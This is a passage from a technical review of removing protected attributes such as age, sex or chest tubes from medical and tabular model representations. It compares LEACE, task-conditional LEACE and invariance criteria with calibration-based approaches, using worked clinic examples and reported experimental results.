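*z*′ = *z* − Σ^(1/2)*P*Σ^(−1/2)(*z* − *m*),

where *P* is the projection onto the directions Σ^(−1/2)*c*₀ and Σ^(−1/2)*c*₁. The steps are the same as for LEACE (whiten, project, unwhiten), but the directions come from comparing older and younger people with the same diagnosis. The method removes up to two directions, where LEACE removes one. Of all linear corrections that make both covariances zero, it changes the representation least. The hospital needs diagnoses to fit the formula but not to apply it to new patients.

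In the clinic example, *c*₀ and *c*₁ both point along the second number, the age number. Task-conditional LEACE leaves the disease number unchanged and replaces each patient's age number with the share of patients with the same diagnosis who are older, which is 0.8 for the sick and 0.4 for the healthy.

| Patients | LEACE | SPLINCE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, sick | (0.85, 0.5) | (0.93, 0.77) | (1, 0.8) |
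| Older, healthy | (−0.15, 0.5) | (−0.20, 0.32) | (0, 0.4) |
| Younger, sick | (1.15, 0.5) | (1.27, 0.91) | (1, 0.8) |
| Younger, healthy | (0.15, 0.5) | (0.14, 0.45) | (0, 0.4) |

Only the last column treats patients with the same diagnosis alike, and this would still hold at a clinic with different disease rates. LEACE's guarantee that a linear probe can't read age might not. If half the patients in each age group were sick, the first number after LEACE would average 0.35 for older patients and 0.65 for younger ones, so a linear probe could read age again. After task-conditional LEACE, it would average 0.5 in both groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove more generally that if only the disease rates change, class-conditional invariance still holds but marginal invariance may not.

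He and colleagues also derive a formula for how much ordinary LEACE reduces ranking accuracy, assuming scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.90 within each of the clinic's age groups. After LEACE, the AUROC would be about 0.82 for ranking sick older patients above healthy younger ones, and about 0.95 for ranking sick younger patients above healthy older ones. The comparisons that become less accurate are six times as common as those that become more accurate.

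### Chest tubes and faces

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, in which air escapes around a lung and can make it collapse. The attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

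He and colleagues took representations from a chest X-ray model, applied each eraser and trained new classifiers to detect the disease and the tube. In the third row of the table below, the tube classifier had only the representation. In the fourth, it also had the diagnosis, and they measured how well it picked out tubes among images with the same diagnosis. All figures are AUROCs.

| What the classifier detects | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
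|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's accuracy. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of that loss and hid the tube about equally well among images with the same diagnosis. Neither method reduced the neural network's accuracy much. As the theory predicts, LEACE did the most harm in comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. With LEACE, the linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube was 0.81 for untreated pneumothoraces but only about 0.61 for treated ones.

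Tubes are a known shortcut for pneumothorax detectors, so task-conditional LEACE might have done better only because it left the shortcut in place. He and colleagues tested this on images without tubes, where the shortcut cannot help, and task-conditional LEACE still had a higher AUROC than LEACE (0.854 against 0.808).

After LEACE, a classifier could still identify treated patients among people with the same diagnosis, but an audit could miss this leak. The representation alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, while the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886, so an auditor who compared the two figures would find no leak beyond the diagnosis. The same audit would rate task-conditional LEACE as leakier than LEACE, because the permitted link through the diagnosis raises its AUROC.

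A third method subtracts whatever a linear regression on the attribute predicts, as Kim and colleagues did with age. In this test, it did worse than no erasure, raising a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. The regression's coefficient for the tube includes some of the difference that pneumothorax causes, so subtracting the prediction creates a new difference between treated and untreated patients who have the same diagnosis.

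A chest tube is placed because of pneumothorax, whereas age leads to disease. The theorem depends only on the association, so it applies to both, but the experiment is not direct evidence about removing age.

He and colleagues ran the comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to see how the results vary with the strength of the association. They used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the attribute among people with the same task label, with average AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.90. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear accuracy loss in comparisons between groups. For the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes an extra direction. Averaged over all the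 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The formula for accuracy loss, applied to measurements made before erasure, explained at least 92% of the variation in loss between pairs. A hospital could therefore use it to estimate whether the association is strong enough to justify the conditional method.

### Dependence on the recorded outcome

To fit task-conditional LEACE, a developer needs the attribute and the outcome for the same people, with enough people in every combination. In the chest X-ray data, only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available for fitting each eraser in a space of 768 dimensions. The guarantee was therefore only approximate for new patients. The same problem would arise with age if a disease were rare among the young. What gets removed also depends on the task. A hospital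 that wanted to condition on ten yes-or-no diagnoses at once would need enough patients in each of 1,024 combinations, whereas complete erasure needs no diagnoses.

The guarantee covers only linear signal. Even when He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same representations they released, a neural network still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.655, although the linear classifier fell to chance within each diagnosis. They do not offer a nonlinear version. CF-Net and SPARC act on nonlinear signal, but neither guarantees that a new probe will fail.

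Errors in the recorded outcome affect what gets removed. Suppose the clinic's doctors had missed half of the sick younger patients, so the records list 5 as sick and 95 as healthy. Among people recorded as healthy, signs of disease would then appear in 5 of the 95 younger patients and none of the 60 older ones. A representation that showed these signs would count as revealing age, so an eraser would target them, even though they are needed to find the missed patients.

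Accurate records can also reflect injustice. In the earlier example of prejudiced employers and loan defaults, default is the outcome being predicted, so this approach leaves the link between group and default in place. It therefore suits diagnosis better than lending.

Even with perfect records, class-conditional invariance can rule out useful predictions. In the example of the faint shadow, the model that combines the shadow with age violates the condition because it scores equally sick people differently by age. Only the model that ignores age satisfies it, and that model is less accurate and not calibrated by group. Parikh and colleagues derive the general conflict between the condition and calibration from known theorems. The conflict disappears if the image is enough to determine the diagnosis, so the condition does the least harm to predictions when the disease is easy to see.

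The attribute may also change what a disease looks like. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart conditions, which look very different on children's and adults' electrocardiograms, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret them. Parikh and colleagues warn that if older patients tend to have more severe disease than younger ones with the same diagnosis, class-conditional invariance will hide this difference too.

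## Fifth view: keep the information and judge the decisions

Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a medical model to be fair. They would leave information about age in place and compare how well the model performs in each group of patients. In a 2026 paper that replaces the earlier one, Parikh and colleagues, including Petersen as joint first author, now call invariance undesirable as well as insufficient.

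### Why invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient

A representation that fails a test for traces of age may not be flawed, because signs of disease alone can reveal age. A developer who wants equal error rates can get them directly by choosing suitable thresholds.

Passing the test guarantees little, because a representation that hides age in a developer's curated data may still reveal it in data from a hospital's ordinary patients. Even class-conditional invariance can fail if one group's disease looks different at the hospital.

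Matching groups can also require a model to treat similar patients differently. In the worked example, LEACE gives a sick older patient a disease number of 0.85 and a sick younger one 1.15. Petersen and colleagues think that people who ask for invariant representations usually want patients with the same physiology to get the same prediction, which is a different goal.

They also see a possible benefit in letting a network learn its own version of an attribute. A model given "over 60" as an input has only a crude category to work with, whereas one that learns from images could pick up a continuous feature, such as how much the lungs have aged, and keep only what matters for the disease. Such a feature might also serve mixed-race or non-binary patients, who do not fit the usual categories. The researchers call this picture idealised, but in support they cite Glocker and colleagues' finding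 that a network trained on disease reveals much less about demographics than one trained to predict them. That finding shows that the network keeps less demographic information, but not that what it keeps is relevant to the disease.

### Severity

A diagnosis can cover both mild and severe disease. Suppose the clinic records only whether patients are sick, but severity could be graded from 1 to 10. Sick older patients are spread evenly from 4 to 10, and sick younger patients from 1 to 7. Class-conditional invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in both groups of sick patients. One way to achieve this is to replace each sick patient's severity with their rank among the sick patients in their age group, scaled from 0 to 1.

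| Severity | Code if older | Code if younger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.67 | none this severe |

An older patient at grade 7 now has the same code as a younger patient at grade 4. If the hospital treats the highest codes first, it will treat a younger patient at grade 6 before an older one at grade 8. The other obvious solution is to give every sick patient the same code, which discards severity altogether. An audit of error rates would miss the problem in both cases, because the model could still flag every sick patient.

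A developer with severity records could match patients on severity as well as diagnosis. But Petersen and colleagues point out that one label often hides unrecorded subtypes. They also argue that if breast or fat tissue obscures the disease more in one group's images, a good model should be less confident for that group, which invariance doesn't allow. The harm from invariance depends on how much the groups differ in severity or image quality, which will vary by disease.

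### The same test result at two ages

Suppose the clinic uses a test that detects 90% of sick patients and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones, at any age. In the older group, 36 of the 40 sick patients and 6 of the 60 healthy ones test positive. In the younger group, 9 of the 10 sick patients and 9 of the 90 healthy ones test positive.

| | Older | Younger | Age ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
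| Positive and sick | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Positive and healthy | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Risk after a positive test | 86% | 50% | 75% |
| Negative but sick | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Negative and healthy | 54 | 81 | 135 |
| Risk after a negative test | 6.9% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

As with the faint shadow, a positive result is equally strong evidence at both ages (it multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9), but fewer younger patients have the disease. Class-conditional invariance requires a model here not to use age, so it has to give everyone who tests positive a 75% chance of disease, which is too low for older patients and too high for younger ones.

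The harm depends on the decision that follows:

- If an operation is worthwhile only above a risk of 80%, the model that ignores age recommends it to nobody, and 36 sick older patients go without.
- If the operation is worthwhile above 60%, that model recommends it to all 60 people who test positive. They include 18 younger patients for whom it is not worthwhile on average, 9 of whom are healthy.
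- If a follow-up scan is worthwhile above 5%, the model denies it to the 58 older patients who test negative, 4 of whom are sick.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* defends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they help, and then applying one threshold to everybody. For example, women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for women.

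Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that doctors should use every readily observed characteristic that predicts illness, whether or not it causes the illness. A doctor who knows one more fact about a patient can always ignore it, so the extra fact cannot make the best achievable decision worse. The argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that doctors act in their patients' interests.

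Calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A bank could score loan applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their incomes. If applicants of different races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* compares this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole districts. An auditor therefore also has to check whether the model left out useful information.

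### Diabetes screening

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines diabetes screening using survey data on about 18,000 American adults. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%. A model that used age and body mass index but not race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. As a result, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would have one that was not worthwhile.

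People who want to judge a model by its decisions also disagree about this example. With accurate risk estimates and a single threshold of 1.5%, screening would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes but less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. The clinic could equalise these rates at 0.7% by screening white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. It would then test some white patients who have little to gain and turn away Asian patients who have more to gain. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reject this policy, whereas Petersen and colleagues consider equal error rates a possible aim. A gap in error rates is a good reason to investigate a model, but this gap arises because the groups differ in risk, and closing it would harm patients in both groups.

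Better calibration may still bring only small benefits. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) sets the cost of a test at 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at 70, so a patient with risk *p* gains 70*p* − 1 from screening. An Asian patient with a true risk of 2% who misses the test loses 0.4. A white patient with a risk of 1.3% who is tested loses 0.09. Most patients get the same recommendation whether or not the model uses race, and the rest are close to the screening threshold, where the decision matters least. If a test costs $100, using race is worth about $1.50 per person on average, and nearly $8 for Asian patients.

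Coots and colleagues therefore accept that other concerns, such as patients' trust in doctors, could justify leaving race out. Including race would benefit minority patients about ten times more if there were only enough tests for the riskiest half of the population. Both of their models used age, so the study does not measure the harm from removing it.

### Calibrating to which disease rate?

Petersen has since questioned calibration by group. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, note that it ties each group's scores to the disease rate for that group in the training data. They propose converting all scores to a common rate *π*\*. A score *r* from a group with disease rate *π* becomes

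*r*′ = (*π*\*/*π*)*r* / [(*π*\*/*π*)*r* + ((1 − *π*\*)/(1 − *π*))(1 − *r*)].

In the clinic, with *π*\* set to the overall rate of 25%, the scores of 86% and 50% both become 75%, so the method gives the same answer as ignoring age.

This makes sense for chest drains, which Kina and Petersen studied. A drain is a treatment, so its link with disease in a dataset depends on when patients had their X-rays, which may differ at another hospital. It makes less sense for age when ageing itself raises the risk of disease, because younger patients really are ill less often. The choice between the two kinds of calibration depends on whether the difference in disease rates will hold where the model is used.

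### The dominance theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues offer a more general argument for judging decisions by their results. In their example, a college has a limited number of places, and the value of admitting an applicant with characteristics *x* is

*u*(*x*) = P(graduates if admitted | *x*) + *λ*·1[applicant belongs to the target group].

The last term adds *λ* for applicants from a group the college wants to admit more of. People may disagree about how large *λ* should be, but it cannot be negative. One policy strongly dominates another if it uses no more places and everybody prefers it, whatever their *λ*.

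The theorem states that for almost every population, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly dominated. The same holds for counterfactual fairness and for two causal criteria related to equalized odds. With finitely many kinds of people, a population is a list of probabilities, one for each kind. A list drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero chance of being an exception, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly one half. Exceptions do exist, and the theorem does not quantify how much better the dominating policy is.

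The proof is easiest to follow for equal error rates:

1. An undominated policy must admit everyone above some cut-off in each group. Otherwise the college could swap a weaker applicant for a stronger one from the same group.
2. Equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate tie the two cut-offs together, and the number of places then fixes both.
3. The rates among applicants who would not graduate must also be equal, but there is nothing left to adjust. They can match only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the population breaks the match.

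Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the argument also counts against people who would keep the information but require equal error rates.

The theorem assumes that everybody agrees on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group. People may differ only in how much weight they give to group membership. The theorem doesn't cover anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake. It also requires the benefit to vary continuously between people, which excludes the version of the clinic in which signs of disease are perfectly visible. In that version, a perfect detector satisfies path-specific fairness, and no policy can improve on it.

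A second theorem shows that, in the college example, path-specific fairness, one of the causal rules, forces the college to admit everybody with the same probability, regardless of test scores. The argument starts with the kind of applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance among the applicant's possible counterparts in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group has this same chance. The rule then gives that chance to every remaining applicant too, because their counterparts all have it.

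This argument holds only if race affects scores unpredictably, so that an applicant could have had any score if they had belonged to the other group. If a change of race shifted every score by the same amount, the college could use two cut-offs that differed by that amount. Chiappa and Gillam's linear model has such constant effects, but Nilforoshan and colleagues expect them to be rare in practice.

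### Biased records

Accuracy is a poor guide to fairness if the records are wrong. Suppose doctors diagnosed only 6 of the 9 sick younger patients who tested positive. A model calibrated to the records would give younger patients a risk of 6/18, or 33%, after a positive test, and an audit against the same records would find no error.

Such gaps can arise from unequal testing. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that developers often count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, the records miss more of that group's disease. A model trained on these records may underestimate the group's risk and so discourage doctors from testing its members in future.

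Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured how faulty labels affect an audit by age. They trained models to outline breast tumours on scans and scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference. A model scored 0.040 lower for patients of about 40 and under than for those over 55 when the reference outlines came from experts. Using outlines drawn by software as the reference raised the same model's measured gap to 0.056, an overstatement of 40%. Training on the software's outlines widened the true gap to 0.066.

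These results limit what an audit can show, but they are not a reason to prefer erasure, which leaves faulty labels unchanged. Information about groups can help to correct those labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* that biased labels change how clearly groups separate inside a model, and they used that separation to reduce the bias.

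### Later misuse

An audit of one model's decisions does not cover a classifier that somebody else later trains on the same representations. Kina and Petersen trained such classifiers on a medical foundation model without changing the model. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain. One classifier became overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about the rest. A classifier trained on stored information may therefore learn a shortcut that its developer did not intend.

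Their remedy adjusts the scores and leaves the representation unchanged. For a network that they trained in full, it raised AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where the drain was misleading, but lowered it from nearly 1 to 0.73 on images where the drain was a reliable clue. The adjustment requires knowing whether each patient has a drain. Someone who wanted to discriminate would have no reason to apply it, so it does not answer the argument from least privilege, which concerns recipients whom the hospital cannot supervise.

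Parikh and colleagues found that ordinary training stored more demographic information than accurate prediction required, and they recommend reducing it to the smallest amount that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair. This partial concession brings them close to the fourth view, although they do not require complete invariance within each diagnosis.

### Missing outcomes

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that checking error rates and calibration requires true outcomes, even for people who received a negative prediction, while checking demographic parity requires only the predictions. Marginal invariance can also be checked without outcomes.

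Auditing a model only on tested patients can be badly misleading. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. They trained the models only on patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test. The models' AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.77 among tested patients, but between 0.38 and 0.48 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had to judge the untested patients by serious heart problems or death within 30 days, an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnosis.

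They attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually has the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore accompany disease that the ECG does not show, and a model may learn to treat a normal-looking ECG as a warning sign. Models trained on forms of heart disease that do show on an ECG still had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients.

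The clinic would face a milder version of this problem if it followed up only the 60 patients who tested positive. It could confirm that 86% of the older ones and 50% of the younger ones were sick, but it would not learn that the test had missed four older patients and one younger one. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers filling such gaps with predicted outcomes, which makes the audit depend on a second model. The clinic could instead examine a random sample of the 140 patients who tested negative, but only five of them were sick, so a small sample would reveal little about which age group's sick patients the test missed more often.

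## Must removing the attribute cost accuracy?

Marginal invariance implies demographic parity, so any limit on accuracy under parity also applies to a model whose representation contains no information about the attribute. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved such a limit in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a model gives positive predictions at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in those groups add up to at least the difference between the groups in how often the outcome actually occurs.

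### The prevalence bound

Let *π*₁ and *π*₀ be the shares of older and younger patients who are sick, and let *e*₁ and *e*₀ be the model's error rates in the two groups. Under parity, the model flags the same share *s* of each group. The proof has two steps:

- Within a group, the number of flagged patients minus the number of sick ones equals the false alarms minus the missed cases. This difference cannot be larger than the total number of errors, so *e*₁ ≥ |*π*₁ − *s*| and *e*₀ ≥ |*s* − *π*₀|.
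- Adding the two gives *e*₁ + *e*₀ ≥ |*π*₁ − *s*| + |*s* − *π*₀| ≥ |*π*₁ − *π*₀|, because going from *π*₁ to *π*₀ by way of *s* cannot be shorter than going directly.

In the clinic, the bound is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A perfect test flags 40 older and 10 younger patients. If the clinic has to flag 25 in each group instead, it misses 15 sick older patients and flags 15 healthy younger ones. The error rates are 0.15 and 0.15, which meets the bound exactly. So do other choices:

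| Flagged in each group | Sick older patients missed | Healthy younger patients flagged | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0 | 30 | 0.30 |

The bound therefore limits the total error but not how it is divided among the groups, except that at least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more. If a missed disease is worse than an unnecessary scan, the clinic should prefer the option in the last row.

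Removing the attribute can make predictions much less accurate for a small group while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose the clinic had 900 older patients and 100 younger ones and flagged 40% of each group. It would make 30 errors, all affecting younger patients, so the error rate would be 3% overall but 30% among younger patients.

If the clinic tolerates some difference in flag rates, the bound falls by that amount. Flagging 35 older and 15 younger patients leaves a gap of 0.20, and the error rates then add up to 0.10.

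Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult census dataset, in which 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000. They trained a network to predict who earned more than that and an adversary to recover sex from the network's representation, and they varied the adversary's weight.

| Weight of the adversary | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
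| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

Raising the adversary's weight to 5 closed most of the gap and added only 0.020 to the summed error. Raising it to 50 barely narrowed the gap further but added another 0.065. The bound does not explain that second increase, since it allows a summed error as low as about 0.17 at either weight. The ordinary network's summed error was already above 0.197, the bound for exact parity, so the theorem did not require any further loss of accuracy. The theorem is most restrictive when a model is accurate and the groups differ greatly.

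### When training and deployment data match

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue that removal cannot be both effective and harmless if the patients a model will serve come from the same distribution as its training data. Removal is effective, in their terms, if it takes out information about the attribute that ordinary training would have stored. It is harmless if the new representation keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the diagnosis.

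They assume, as Jones and Glocker do, that an image consists of features that the disease causes and features that the attribute causes. They also assume that ordinary training stores whatever helps to predict the diagnosis and ignores the rest. The argument then runs:

1. If removal is effective, ordinary training had stored some of the attribute's features. Those features must have helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, even once the disease's features were known.
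2. The new representation lacks the attribute's features. If removal is also harmless, those features must be useless in deployment.
3. If the two sets of data have the same distribution, the features cannot be useful in one and useless in the other.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge an exception when a model has too little training data. Such a model may pick up irrelevant traces of the attribute, and removing the attribute could help by giving the model less to learn.

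The proof also assumes that a representation independent of the attribute does not use the attribute's features, which is not always true. Suppose a disease makes a patch of lung look lighter in older patients and darker in younger ones, and is equally common in both groups. A network could use signs of ageing to interpret the patch and then store only the diagnosis. That representation is independent of age and loses no accuracy. The clinic cannot use this solution because the diagnosis is more common among its older patients.

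The theorem does not establish whether removing the attribute can help when deployment differs from training. Jones and colleagues distinguished three ways in which groups can differ in a dataset and simulated each by altering one group's records in medical image collections.

| Source of difference | What differs between groups | How the researchers simulated it |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the same disease looks | Made the images of half of one group's sick patients less sharp |
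| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Dropped half of that group's sick patients |
| Annotation | How doctors label the same condition | Relabelled half of that group's sick patients as healthy |

Any of these can lead an ordinary model to use the attribute. For example, if hospitals with different diagnostic habits serve different populations, a model can raise its score by learning which population a patient belongs to.

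The experiments covered two collections of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of eye images. Pairing each collection with its available attributes (sex, race, age or skin type) gave 11 combinations, which took 660 training runs. When training and test images came from the same unaltered data, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups in every combination.

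The researchers then trained on the altered data and tested on the unaltered data. Removal helped the altered group when the difference was in presentation and the attribute was easy to read from the images. It gave little benefit when the difference was in prevalence or annotation. When the attribute was hard to read, removal lowered accuracy for both groups, whatever the difference. A class-conditional version of the method showed the same trends.

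The researchers suggest that an attribute is hard to read when its features overlap with those of the disease, and that removing the attribute then damages the disease features too. If so, chest X-rays are a favourable case for removing age, because age is easy to read from them. But removing age still helps only if the difference between age groups disappears in deployment, and it will persist if older patients are sicker because of ageing. The researchers also treat the unaltered collections as free of bias, which real collections rarely are.

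### Experiments with altered disease rates

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The datasets were Adult, a Dutch census, American communities' crime rates, Taiwanese credit records and the Florida reoffending data. The X-ray tasks were detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and detecting an enlarged heart. The attribute was sex, except in the reoffending data, where it was race, and the crime data, where it was whether a community had an above-median share of Black residents.

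For the tabular data, they varied how much the outcome's frequency differed between groups. They kept the natural rates, equalised them, or removed 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group with fewer. For the X-rays, they removed half of the positive images of women. They did 1,800 runs on tabular data and 60 on X-rays.

Their main method, Fair Normalizing Flows, learns a separate reversible map for each group, as MUtE does. The table shows average results after half the positive cases were removed. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates.

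| Task | AUROC: ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional | Equalized-odds gap: ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
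| Edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the tabular data, marginal invariance lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and widened the equalized-odds gap in four of the five datasets, though it did cut the gap in positive predictions to 0.05 or less, as intended. Class-conditional invariance lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 and narrowed the equalized-odds gap in every dataset except the crime data, where one combination of group and outcome had fewer than 80 rows. Both methods usually worsened calibration by group.

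The results for equalized odds are less certain than they appear in the table, because the figures Parikh and colleagues list for individual runs in their appendix do not match the class-conditional averages. On Adult, these runs have an AUROC of 0.84 and equalized-odds gaps between 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.86 and 0.08 in the table.

The gap also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap on Adult is 0.39 for the ordinary model and 0.06 under marginal invariance, because the altered model gives hardly anybody a positive prediction, which leaves little room for a gap. In both sets of figures, class-conditional invariance reduced AUROC less than marginal invariance did on all five tabular datasets.

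The researchers also tested their theorem that class-conditional invariance still holds when outcome rates change, while marginal invariance may not. They trained models on data with equal outcome rates and tested them on data with increasingly different rates. The gap in positive predictions under marginal invariance grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

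The summed error rates in the study's evaluations never fell below the prevalence bound, but some were far above it. On the Dutch census with its natural rates, the bound for exact parity is about 0.29, while the error rates under marginal invariance added up to 0.70. Part of the excess came from altering the whole representation. On the version of the Dutch data in the table, matching only the distribution of the final score between groups gave an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, with the same near-zero gap in positive predictions. About half of the loss in AUROC therefore came from protecting more than that single score.

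On the X-rays, marginal invariance lowered AUROC by only about 0.01 and narrowed the equalized-odds gap, probably in part because the ordinary edema model overstated the difference between the sexes. That model flagged men about 15 percentage points more often than women, although edema was only about 10 points more common in men. Removing some information about sex would correct that excess. With marginal invariance at medium strength, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02, but at the highest strength it rose again to 0.05.

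Removal was also incomplete. A probe predicted sex from the ordinary representations with an AUROC of 0.98, and still reached 0.62 to 0.64 after the strongest marginal treatment. The X-ray results therefore show how partly removing sex affects accuracy, which may differ from the effect of fully removing age.

### Methods that fail to remove the attribute

Accuracy can seem unaffected by removing an attribute when the attribute has not actually been removed. Parikh and colleagues first tried adversarial training on the X-rays, with eight strengths and five random seeds. Disease AUROC stayed at about 0.84 and the gap in positive predictions narrowed, but new probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Weak pressure against an attribute can thus improve a model without hiding the attribute. They suggest that earlier reports of benefits from removing demographic information may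 reflect the same failure.

They then compared 51 configurations of many methods on the edema task, using one seed. These are some of the results:

| Method | Disease AUROC | Best probe's AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Ordinary training with a compressed representation | 0.833 | 0.554–0.803 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| LEOPARD | 0.829–0.834 | 0.834–0.876 |
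| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |

LEACE kept disease AUROC high, but nonlinear probes could still predict sex as well as before. Obliviator hid sex almost completely but lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.09. Compressing the representation, without any fairness goal, removed much of the information about sex and lowered AUROC by only 0.007. The comparison used a single seed, so it does not establish general limits of these methods.

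The same problem could affect the experiments by Jones and colleagues. They chose settings at which the adversary failed to recover the attribute, but a new probe might have recovered it. If so, the results understate how much full removal reduces accuracy.

### Separable and entangled attributes

The loss of accuracy also depends on how a network represents information. Removing gender damages performance on the task if both rely on the same directions in the network's representations, but it can have little effect if gender lies along directions that the task does not use.

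Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) studied this in systems that recognise people by their voice, gaze, gait, or how they type and touch a screen (*Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*). They applied four removal methods to representations from 11 models and 9 datasets, then measured how well probes could predict gender. They also measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept strangers and wrongly reject the right person at the same rate. The prevalence bound does not apply directly, because the task is to recognise individuals, not to predict an outcome that is more common in one group.

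| Model | Removal method | Gender accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice (ECAPA-TDNN) | Adversarial | 86.1% → 52.1% | 0.90% → 0.97% |
| Touch and motion (BehaveFormer) | Adversarial | 63.5% → 53.4% | 12.2% → 13.0% |
| Touch and motion (BehaveFormer) | Variable elimination | 63.5% → 55.4% | 12.2% → 44.7% |
| Touch only (Type2Branch) | Adversarial | 62.7% → 65.2% | 8.1% → 11.6% |
| Touch only (Type2Branch) | Variable elimination | 62.7% → 59.3% | 8.1% → 26.6% |

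Of the three models, the voice model encoded gender most clearly, yet adversarial removal reduced the probe's accuracy to near chance with almost no effect on recognition. Khan and colleagues conclude that the way gender information is arranged predicts the loss of accuracy better than the amount of information does. They describe gender as separable from identity in voice representations but entangled with it in typing and touch.

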